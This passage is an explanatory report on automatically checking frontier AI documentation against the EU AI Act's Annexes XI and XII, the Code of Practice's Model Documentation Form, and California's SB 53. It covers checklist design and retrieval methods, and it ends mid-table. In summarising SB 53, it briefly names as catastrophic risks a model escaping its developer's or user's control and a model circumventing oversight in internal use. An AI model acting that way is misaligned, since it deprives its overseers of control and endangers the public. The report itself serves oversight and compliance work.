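# Automated checking of frontier AI documentation against the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

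## What the EU and California require developers to document

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both require companies that build highly capable AI models to document those models, and both specify what the documentation must contain. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI generally and has a chapter on the models underlying products such as chatbots. SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. It addresses catastrophic risks from the largest models, mainly by requiring developers to publish documentation.

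Both laws set out these duties as lists, so a reader can check a developer's documents against each item. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions about a document and follow written instructions. To use one as a checker, a person gives it the developer's documents and one requirement from the law, and it returns a verdict on whether the documents meet that requirement, address it only vaguely or leave it out. The check is limited by what the lists contain and by which documents the person running it can obtain.

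### Which developers and models the laws cover

The AI Act's documentation duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act explains that a model becomes an "AI system" only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", often supply their models to other firms that build such systems, and the Act entitles these downstream firms to information about the model. The current text, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether from inside or outside the Union.

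The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classes as having systemic risk, meaning roughly that the models are capable enough for harm to spread on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Developers may contest the presumption, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite its size.

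California sets its compute threshold ten times higher. The statute, reproduced in the online AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a *large* frontier developer. Most of the documentation duties apply only to large frontier developers.

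A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside SB 53. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must produce a short factual report but need not explain how it manages risk. Both thresholds may change. The Commission can amend the EU figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions.

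### Annex XI and Annex XII

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page in its consolidated edition of the Act, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four things to produce:

- technical documentation that covers at least the contents of Annex XI, for the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) and national authorities to request
- information for downstream companies that covers at least the contents of Annex XII, and that enables them to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations
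- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public, "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office

The first section of Annex XI applies to all general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* and the European Commission's *Annex XII* overlap a good deal on it:

| Subject | Annex XI, Section 1 (authorities) | Annex XII (downstream companies) |
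| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means needed for integration | Yes | Yes |
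| Interaction with outside hardware and software; relevant software versions | No | Where applicable |
| Design and training process | Methods, key design choices with reasons and assumptions, what the model is meant to optimise for | No |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type, provenance, curation, number of data points, scope, how the developer obtained and selected the data, measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases | Type, provenance and curation |
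| Computing resources and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Known or estimated | No |

Authorities can thus find out how the developer made the model, while downstream companies learn mainly how to use it.

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. The developer must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe any adaptations to the model, including alignment and fine-tuning, and its adversarial testing, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also describe the system architecture, where applicable, and explain how the software components feed into each other.

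Such qualifiers appear throughout the annexes. All of Section 1 applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", and its entry on data is also qualified by "where applicable". If the documentation has nothing for one of these entries, the developer may have left something out or the entry may not apply to its model, and a reader cannot always tell which from the document alone.

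A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the Annex XI and Annex XII documentation. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The lists date from 2024, and the EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is meant to simplify the Act's implementation and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amendments listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) don't change Article 53, either annex, the systemic-risk classification or the fines for developers of general-purpose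 models, so a checklist based on the 2024 wording is still accurate for those parts. It may need updating later, because the Commission can amend both annexes by delegated act as the technology develops.

### The Code of Practice and its form

The annexes mostly don't specify how much detail developers must give. For example, "the number of data points" could mean an exact count or a rough order of magnitude. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can use to show they meet their duties, contains much of the missing detail. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

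The Code's documentation chapter (text in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025) commits signatories to have a defined set of information on file when they place a model on the market. They must update this information when the facts change and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release. They must also publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream companies can request information. If a downstream company needs more than the standard set to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer must supply it within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. Signatories must also control the quality and integrity of the records and retain them as evidence of compliance.

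The Code's appendix, the *Model Documentation Form*, defines that set of information. Signatories may fill in the Form or record the same facts in some other way. Each entry has three boxes, one each for the AI Office, the national authorities and the downstream companies, and a cross in a box marks the entry as meant for that audience. For several numerical entries the required precision depends on who is reading:

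| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Number of data points | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Training time | Calendar days and hardware days | One of four ranges | Not included |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
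| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, at least two significant figures | The same | Not included |

A downstream company therefore learns only a range for a model's parameter count, such as 100 billion to 500 billion, although Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" without mentioning ranges.

The Form recommends short answers for its descriptive entries: 20 words for the architecture, 100 for the design specifications, 200 for measures against bias in the data, and 400 for the training process. Its example for the architecture is "a transformer architecture", which names the design behind most language models. A checker that treated short answers as evasive would wrongly flag answers that follow the Form exactly. It could also wrongly flag "N/A", which the Form permits in several places. For instance, a developer may enter "N/A" for energy use if its hardware or computing supplier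 has withheld critical information, but it should then disclose what kind of information it lacks. For intended uses, the developer can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts.

The Form does not match the annexes exactly. Annex XI lists the technical means for integrating the model, but the Form marks that entry only for downstream providers. The Form also includes an entry for the computation needed to run the model on a benchmark task, which Annex XI does not list.

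A much larger difference is that the Form has no entries for Section 2 of Annex XI, which covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture. The Code deals with these in Measure 10.1 of its Safety and Security Chapter instead. The developer of a model with systemic risk could therefore complete the whole Form without describing how it tested the model, and a checklist based only on the Form would miss the part of Annex XI that bears most directly on safety.

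A complete Form does not prove compliance either. Under the Code, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. According to the Omnibus's preamble, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Harmonised European standards would give that presumption for the duties they cover. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, but the Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. Developers who follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

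### SB 53's framework and transparency report

Before SB 53, the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The California legislature found that not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website and comply with it.

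The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

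1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice
2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations
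6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. securing unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that the company carries all this out
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

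Unlike the EU's Form, the list specifies no units, ranges or word counts, and each developer defines its own capability thresholds. Several of its ten items combine two or more requirements, so a checker needs them split into parts narrow enough to get one verdict each.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

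Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an existing one, before or when it deploys that model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model.

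SB 53 lets developers include these facts in a system card or model card rather than in a separate document titled "transparency report". Many developers release such a card with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The required information may therefore be anywhere in a long document written for other purposes, and a search for the statute's wording may not find it.

The law also lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A checker should therefore treat an explained redaction differently from an unexplained omission.

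### Which documents outsiders can read

The EU documents go mostly to authorities and business partners, while California's go mostly to the public.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex XI documentation | Developers of general-purpose models; Section 2 only for systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Annex XII information | Developers of general-purpose models | Downstream companies, without a prior request under the Code |
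| Summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models | Everyone |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | Frontier developers; risk summaries only from large ones | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

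A researcher or journalist can check a developer against SB 53's ten elements using only the developer's website, but cannot do the same for Annex XI. If a system card omits energy consumption, that shows only that the developer did not publish the figure there; it may well be in a file that the AI Office could request. The Code encourages signatories to consider making the information public but does not commit them to it. Any Annex XI result based on public documents therefore measures voluntary openness and should not be called a compliance score.

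Even the AI Office does not automatically receive the whole file. Under the Form's terms, it must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the task. National authorities request documentation through the AI Office, typically to assess a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model. Confidentiality rules protect whatever the developer hands over, including trade secrets.

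California also requires large frontier developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have communicated in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public can check whether a developer's framework describes an approach to internal use, which is the tenth element, but cannot read the resulting assessments.

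### Enforcement and penalties

In the EU, the duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market from that date. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and the Omnibus did not change when enforcement began. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained its enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

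The AI Office has been holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers since 2025. It describes them as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. A formal request for documents must specify the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and the deadline, according to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 91*.

Downstream companies can also report developers to the AI Office if they think the developers have breached their obligations, through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). People who work with a developer can report to the AI Office through a separate whistleblower tool, which the Commission described in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

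Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act's rules, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a request. Before it decides, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response. When setting the amount, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

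SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its penalties are far smaller than the EU AI Act's. A court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can bring the case. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that omits its transparency report breaks the law without facing this penalty.

A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework. It is also liable for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Reading the documents can reveal an incomplete framework or report, but evidence that a company ignores its framework in practice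 usually has to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects the employees best placed to provide that evidence by barring frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a suspected violation to the Attorney General on reasonable grounds.

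## Turning the legal text into checkable items

Someone first has to break the legal lists into items that a checker can each give a single verdict. Annex XI, for example, lists "the architecture and number of parameters" as one point, but a developer can describe the architecture and withhold the number, so one verdict can't cover both. Mistakes at this stage recur in every later check. If the person writing the items drops a qualifier, the checker will hold every developer to a stricter rule than the one in the law.

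### From a legal sentence to an item

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) give explicit rules for this kind of splitting in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They manually split Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which cover high-risk AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Following an engineering standard, they treated a requirement as a combination of a condition, a subject, a modal verb such as "shall", an action and a constraint on that action. They took each of the smallest numbered or lettered units in the text as a candidate requirement, and split it further if it contained separate blocks of text or more than one modal verb. When a sentence introduced a list, every point inherited the sentence's subject and verb.

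This gave 111 candidates, of which the team removed 24:

- 4 from Article 8, which only makes the later articles binding
- 7 permissions, worded with "may"
- 6 statements about the Commission, other official bodies or the Act itself
- 7 phrases that only introduce the points after them

Four raters then sorted the remaining 87 requirements by type and classed 20 of them as mainly duties to document something. The raters agreed most on this type, with a kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All four worked at the same institution and had backgrounds in AI engineering or research, so they might agree on a reading that a lawyer would reject. Schnitzer and colleagues caution that the agreement shows the raters were consistent, not that they were correct.

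These rules only partly suit the lists for general-purpose models, which Schnitzer and colleagues left out because the wording has a different structure. Section 1 of Annex XI has a single "shall contain" followed by eleven lettered phrases, most of them without their own verb. SB 53 also uses one "shall" for all ten framework elements. Inheritance still works, but modal verbs no longer show where one requirement ends and the next begins. Whoever writes the items has to decide at each "and" or "including" whether the law requires one thing or two. "Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" is two requirements, since a company can have a way of identifying incidents but no plan for responding to them.

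For these lists, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Fix the version of the law. The European Commission's page on Article 53, for instance, follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 and marks what the Omnibus changed.
2. Note who owes the information, and to whom.
3. Split each point until one verdict fits each part, and repeat the introductory words in every part.
4. Replace cross-references with the content they point to.
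5. Copy qualifiers such as "where applicable" into every part they govern.
6. Add any detail that comes from the Code of Practice, and label it as such.

The label matters because the Code is voluntary, so an answer can fall short of the Form and still satisfy the Act. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, marks sources in a similar way in its template for the safety frameworks that developers write under the Code. A key shows which passages come from which part of the Code or the Act, and METR notes where it had to interpret the wording.

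### Five kinds of item

Items differ in what a checker has to look for, and it helps to sort them before writing any instructions.

| Kind | Example | What the item has to specify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fact | Release date | Which fact, and for which version of the model |
| Number with a required precision | Training compute | Unit, precision and audience |
| Narrative description | Training process | The points that the description should cover |
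| Conditional item | Adversarial testing, "where applicable" | The condition, and what would show that it holds |
| Description of an approach | Most SB 53 framework elements | The activity that the developer must explain how it handles |

Even a plain fact such as a model's release date can involve a choice. The *Model Documentation Form* has separate entries for the date of first release through any channel and the date of release on the EU market, while SB 53 lists only "the release date".

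Annex XI mentions a count of floating-point operations only as an example of how to report training compute, and the Form specifies how precise the figure must be. A developer that writes "about 10²⁵ operations" meets the Form's standard for national authorities but not its stricter one for the AI Office. An item worded "states the training compute" would not distinguish between the two standards. The Form also has an entry for how the developer measured or estimated the figure, which is a narrative item and needs a separate verdict.

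Narrative items, such as the Form's entry on the training process, cover several topics in one answer: the main stages, the methods, the design choices and assumptions, and what the model is meant to optimise for. Listing these topics in the item lets a checker see which ones an answer omits, but judging whether each is covered in enough detail is harder.

For a conditional item, a checker must decide both whether the condition holds and whether the required information is there, so it needs "not applicable" as a possible verdict. Sometimes the documents show that the condition holds, as when a system card describes fine-tuning and Annex XI's item on model adaptations therefore applies. If the documents don't mention the condition, the checker usually can't tell whether it holds. SB 53 has conditions too, though it doesn't use the phrase "where applicable". A developer must explain redactions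 only if it made some, and must summarize its risk assessments only if it counts as a large developer. The model's documentation won't normally include the revenue figure that determines whether a developer is large.

It is easy to confuse a description of an approach with a narrative of what the developer did with one model. An approach is what the developer does as a rule, so test results for a single model don't describe one. SB 53's wording also leaves room for disagreement. If a framework states that the company does not use outside assessors and gives its reasons, that arguably describes how the company "approaches" using third parties, even if many readers would want to mark it as a failure. An item worded "Does the developer use third-party assessors?" would settle the legal question against the company without anyone having argued it. It is safer to keep the statute's verb and ask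 how the developer approaches using third parties.

### Splitting SB 53's sixth element

In AGORA's copy of the statute, the sixth element is a single phrase about revisiting and updating the framework, with two further matters after the word "including". It splits into three items:

- Does the framework describe how the developer revisits and updates it?
- Does it state the criteria, if any, that trigger an update?
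- Does it describe how the developer decides that a model is substantially modified, so that a new transparency report is due?

Many frameworks probably promise a review at least once a year, because SB 53 separately requires one. That promise partly addresses the first item and could address the second if a calendar date counts as a criterion. It does not address the third, which concerns changes to models rather than to the framework. The relevant text for the third may well be in a chapter on deployment, far from any discussion of updates. The third item also refers to disclosures under "subdivision (c)", so a checker needs more than the text of the sixth element to identify these as the disclosures in the transparency report.

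METR's template divides the subject differently, into assessment triggers, assessment contents and a changelog. The triggers correspond to SB 53's update criteria, and the changelog is closer to its separate duty to justify material changes. None of the three headings covers when a model counts as substantially modified, so a checklist built from the template, which METR wrote for the EU's Code, would need at least one more item for California.

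Splitting an element into several items also changes scores. Suppose a framework fully covers nine of ten elements and omits the sixth. It scores 9 out of 10, or 90%, if each element counts as one item, but 9 out of 12, or 75%, if the sixth is split into three. Percentages from two checkers are therefore comparable only if both used the same items. Listing the verdicts under each element is usually more informative than a percentage.

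### Splitting Annex XI's point on training data

Annex XI covers training, testing and validation data in one long sentence, which the Form spreads over eight entries:

| Entry in the Form | What the developer supplies | Kind of item | Downstream companies also receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of data | Ticked boxes, such as text or images | Plain fact | Yes |
| Provenance | Ticked boxes, such as web crawling, user data or synthetic data | Plain fact | Yes |
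| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Methods, including annotation; any rights to third-party data | Narrative, partly conditional | No |
| Number of data points | Separate figures for training, testing and validation, with the unit | Number | No |
| Scope and main characteristics | Domain, geography, language and so on, where applicable | Narrative, partly conditional | No |
| Curation | Cleaning, normalisation, augmentation | Narrative | Yes |
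| Detecting unsuitable sources | Methods, if any, for finding illegal content and the like | Conditional | No |
| Detecting biases | Methods, if any | Conditional | No |

The three entries that go to downstream companies match the shorter data point in Annex XII, as the European Commission publishes it. The checklist for a downstream company's copy should therefore leave out the other five entries, or the checker will wrongly report them as missing.

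The count of data points combines several requirements. The developer must say what it is counting (tokens, documents, images, hours of video) and give a figure for each of the three data sets, so "Trained on 15 trillion tokens" supplies only one of the three figures.

Because the last two entries include the words "if any", a developer that writes "we used no methods to detect bias" has answered the question, while one that leaves the entry blank has not. The first disclosure should be marked adequate, even if the practice itself is open to criticism. The bias entry also differs from the Act. Annex XI refers to methods to *detect* biases, in a point that covers all three kinds of data, while the Form's explanation refers to methods to *address* biases in the training data. A checker working from that explanation might look for mitigation and overlook a description of a detection method,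 which is what the Act lists.

### Wording that resists splitting

Annex XI's Section 1 requires information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This phrase can't be an item, because nothing in a document would satisfy it. It modifies every other item in the section, and the annex doesn't specify what the documentation for a smaller or less risky model may leave out. A checker that has to apply the phrase must invent a standard, and may invent a different one for each document. It is probably better to judge each item as if the phrase were absent, attach the phrase as a note, and let a person decide whether the model's size or risk excuses a gap. Annex XII's opening words don't include the phrase, so the number of parameters, which both annexes list, is qualified this way only in Annex XI.

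Some requirements are too open-ended for a fixed checklist. Annex XI's point on compute ends with "other relevant details related to the training", and no finite checklist can establish that a developer has given all of them. SB 53's transparency report must summarize "other steps taken" to fulfil the developer's own framework for the model in question. If the framework promises an outside security review before each release, the transparency report should mention one. A checker therefore has to derive some of its items from the developer's framework, so the list will differ between companies and change whenever a company revises its framework.

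Other terms leave some room for interpretation. SB 53's first element refers to "industry-consensus best practices" but does not name any. A checklist item can cover how the developer incorporates such practices, but judging whether it chose the right ones would require a source outside the statute.

### Matching the two regimes

Some disclosures can serve under both laws, which saves work when a checker has to cover both.

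| Subject | EU annexes | SB 53 | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release date | Annexes XI and XII | Transparency report | Close, but the Form has two dates |
| Intended uses | Annexes XI and XII | Transparency report | Close |
| Restrictions on use | Acceptable use policies | General restrictions or conditions | Close |
| Modalities | Inputs and outputs | Outputs only | Partial |
| Supported languages | No point of their own | Transparency report | None |
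| Risk evaluation | Annex XI, Section 2: evaluation strategies and results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Partial |
| Training data | Annexes XI and XII | None | None |
| Training compute | Annex XI | None | None |
| Energy consumption | Annex XI | None | None |

SB 53 uses compute to help determine which developers it covers, but doesn't require them to publish the figure. Both laws address risk evaluation, but Annex XI requires more detail and SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk. A full Annex XI description that included the catastrophic-risk assessments could meet much of SB 53's requirement, but a short SB 53 summary would rarely be enough for Annex XI. The checker therefore needs to give a separate verdict under each law, even if it finds the same passage for both.

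The EU text closest to SB 53's frameworks is the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice; the annexes have no close counterpart. METR (2026) includes both the chapter and SB 53 in a comparison of rules for frontier developers.

### Common formats for laws and for disclosures

PASTA, a research tool from the University of British Columbia and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, automatically converts different laws into one format. The user describes an AI system in a card with 23 sections, and the tool compares these sections with the articles of each law. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) applied the tool to the EU AI Act, two privacy laws (the EU's GDPR and California's CCPA), Colorado's AI Act and a proposed Canadian AI law, but not to SB 53. The cards described AI systems, not frontier models.

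To add a law, PASTA has a language model turn the law's web page into a table with one row per paragraph, labelled by article and paragraph number. The rest of the program then handles every law the same way, even if laws use different names for their parts. Structuring the AI Act took 95 seconds and cost $3.48 with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025.

The model next scores how relevant each card section is to each article, from 0 to 5, so that the tool doesn't compare, say, a developer's contact details with an article on risk assessment. PASTA skips pairs that score 0 or 1, and a person can review the uncertain ones. This left 2,204 of 4,907 pairs, a cut of about 55%. Yang and colleagues report the cut as 44.9%, but that is the share that remained. They also found that answers became shorter and less accurate when one request contained more than about 15 comparisons, so giving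 a checker a hundred items at once is risky.

PASTA's scores tracked those of legal experts fairly well, but a single row can still combine several checkable items. In Yang and colleagues' example, a paragraph of the Canadian law with four lettered points fills one row. The three questions in SB 53's sixth element would probably share a row too. The tool also counts the AI Act as 113 articles, the number in the main body, so the comparison seems to omit the annexes. The row for Article 53 would then refer to Annex XI without including its text.

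*Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) standardises the disclosures instead. Developers and their suppliers fill in machine-readable cards, one for the overall project and one for each data set and model in it. Every card is a list of attributes with values from a fixed set, such as true or false. A program then applies the AI Act's requirements as if-then rules and predicts whether the whole project complies.

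Checking such cards doesn't require searching for passages or grading prose. The party that knows a component best can document it once, and anyone who uses the component can reuse the card. The check is fast enough to run while a developer is still choosing between data sets. By comparison, Marino and colleagues cite an official estimate that reviewing the documentation of certain high-risk systems takes one to two and a half days. They left it to future work to evaluate the system's accuracy and find ways to verify what people enter.

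For documentation duties, the larger limitation of a true-or-false field is that it leaves the judgement to the developer. If a company marks its data filtering as "true", the reader never sees the description they would need to dispute that answer. The Model Documentation Form is a compromise, with boxes and ranges for simple facts and prose for the rest.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) also uses prose in its templates for documenting high-risk AI systems. It has separate templates for data, models and applications, each for the team responsible, and they refer to one another so that teams don't have to repeat information. A checker has to follow those references, or it will report information as missing when it is in another document.

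### How well language models extract requirements

Language models can also split the legal text into checkable items. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four documents, one of them the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems. The program cuts the text into passages, has a model write out the rules in each one, uses another model call to look for and repair faults, merges duplicates, and marks which rules someone could test objectively. It used GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini, small OpenAI models well behind the current ones.

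The program extracted 63 rules from 21 passages of the AI Act, or 51 after merging. A third of these were testable, compared with 86% of those from the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-data law. On average, the program found a matching rule for 11 of the 20 passages in which human annotators had found one. This 55% coverage was the lowest of the four documents, though with so few passages the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way.

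Whole paragraphs worked better as input than single sentences, which lost the qualifiers around them, or overlapping windows, which produced duplicates. An optional filter uses signal words to find passages that contain obligations. Datla and colleagues warn that it can miss obligations that lack such words or run over several bullet points, and the lists in Annex XI and SB 53 are largely written that way. The fault-finding step raised coverage slightly for GPT-5 mini, from 93% to 94% in a separate test, but lowered it for GPT-4o mini from 89% to 80%. The remaining errors included dropped qualifiers, lost cross-references and failures to distinguish "may", "should" and "shall".

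Merging duties can also cause a check to overlook a missing record. The program combined two duties, one to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and one to record why sensitive data was necessary. Datla and colleagues regard these as one obligation, but in a documentation check it is better to check them separately, because a developer could have written one record and not the other.

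*EURO-5K* (2026) covers an earlier step, finding reporting obligations in EU legislation. Of the passages its trained models flagged, 85% to 87% were genuine obligations, but the models also missed some. The proposed workflow sends low-confidence cases to experts, but this doesn't catch passages the models never flagged. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey on validating AI Act requirements, hypothesizes that language-model agents could map legal obligations to a project's own requirements.

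None of these results concerns Annex XI, Annex XII or SB 53, and today's models would probably do better. Even so, automating this step would save little time. Annex XI and SB 53's two lists contain 35 points in total, which might become about a hundred items. Datla and colleagues give a figure of five to eight minutes per rule for experienced annotators, so the work would take 8 to 13 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. The same list can then be used for every developer until the law changes. A language model is more useful here for proposing splits that a person may have missed.

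## Finding the relevant passage, or establishing that there is none

For each item, a checker has to find the relevant parts of the developer's documents. The checker can read the documents in full, or search them and read only the most promising passages. If it finds nothing, the developer may have left the information out, or the checker may have missed it.

### From matching headings to searching by meaning

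An early tool checked only headings. The entry for *Model Card Regulatory Check* in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools describes an app that compared model cards with a November 2022 draft of the AI Act's Article 13, which covers the information that users of high-risk AI systems must receive. The app scanned each card for a set of expected headings and displayed the results. Such a check is easy to run, but it passes a card that has the right heading above an empty section and fails one that gives the information under a different heading. Different headings are common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found usage information under 97 different headings in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face.

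Later tools search the text itself. A program cuts the documents into passages, often a paragraph or a page long, and ranks them by how well they match the item. Keyword search looks for shared words. Semantic search converts the item and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the item's. Some systems add a reranker, a model that reads the top-ranked passages alongside the item and reorders them. The language model then receives only the top few passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It depends heavily on the search. *StrucChunk* (2026) points out that, for legal texts, a better answering model can't make up for a provision the search missed.

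For SB 53's item on how a developer decides that a model is substantially modified, a framework might contain the sentence "We repeat our assessments after any training run that noticeably raises the model's abilities." A keyword search for "substantially modified" would miss this sentence, but a semantic search would have a fair chance of finding it.

To read documents in full, the checker puts them into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. This is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a compromise between searching and full reading. It is a model that is given an outline of the document and tools to search it and open pages, and it chooses what to read next.

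### What each approach costs and where it fails

Researchers have compared these approaches mostly on manuals, reports and contracts, using models weaker than today's best. The results are therefore only a rough guide to how well a checker would perform on system cards.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 162 questions about the manuals of three industrial machines. The models answered 73.1% correctly with all three manuals in the context window, 65.4% with semantic search and about 61% with keyword search. Including all three manuals used about 248,000 tokens per question and cost 12 cents on average, 26 times as much as semantic search, though response times were similar. At those prices, checking a hundred items one at a time would cost about $12 with the full documents and 45 cents with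 semantic search. Larger models cost more, but the expense is still unlikely to determine which method a regulator chooses.

The model still made many errors when it was given all the manuals. In 27 of 324 paired comparisons, it was right with semantic search and wrong with all the manuals; the reverse happened 52 times. Some of the recorded errors were correct replies that the manuals did not contain the answer, which the grading model marked wrong because the experts' answer relied on outside information. A checker's developers could also mark such correct replies wrong if they test it only on questions that have an answer.

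A checker that reads a system card, its appendices and several older documents in one go could also overlook a sentence because it is in the middle of the input. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports that accuracy at looking up a stored value fell by 14 percentage points when the value was in the middle of a 500,000-token input.

With longer and more visual documents, full reading can lose its advantage. Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, tested several approaches on two sets of questions about reports, papers and similar documents with tables and figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the scores and average input per question were:

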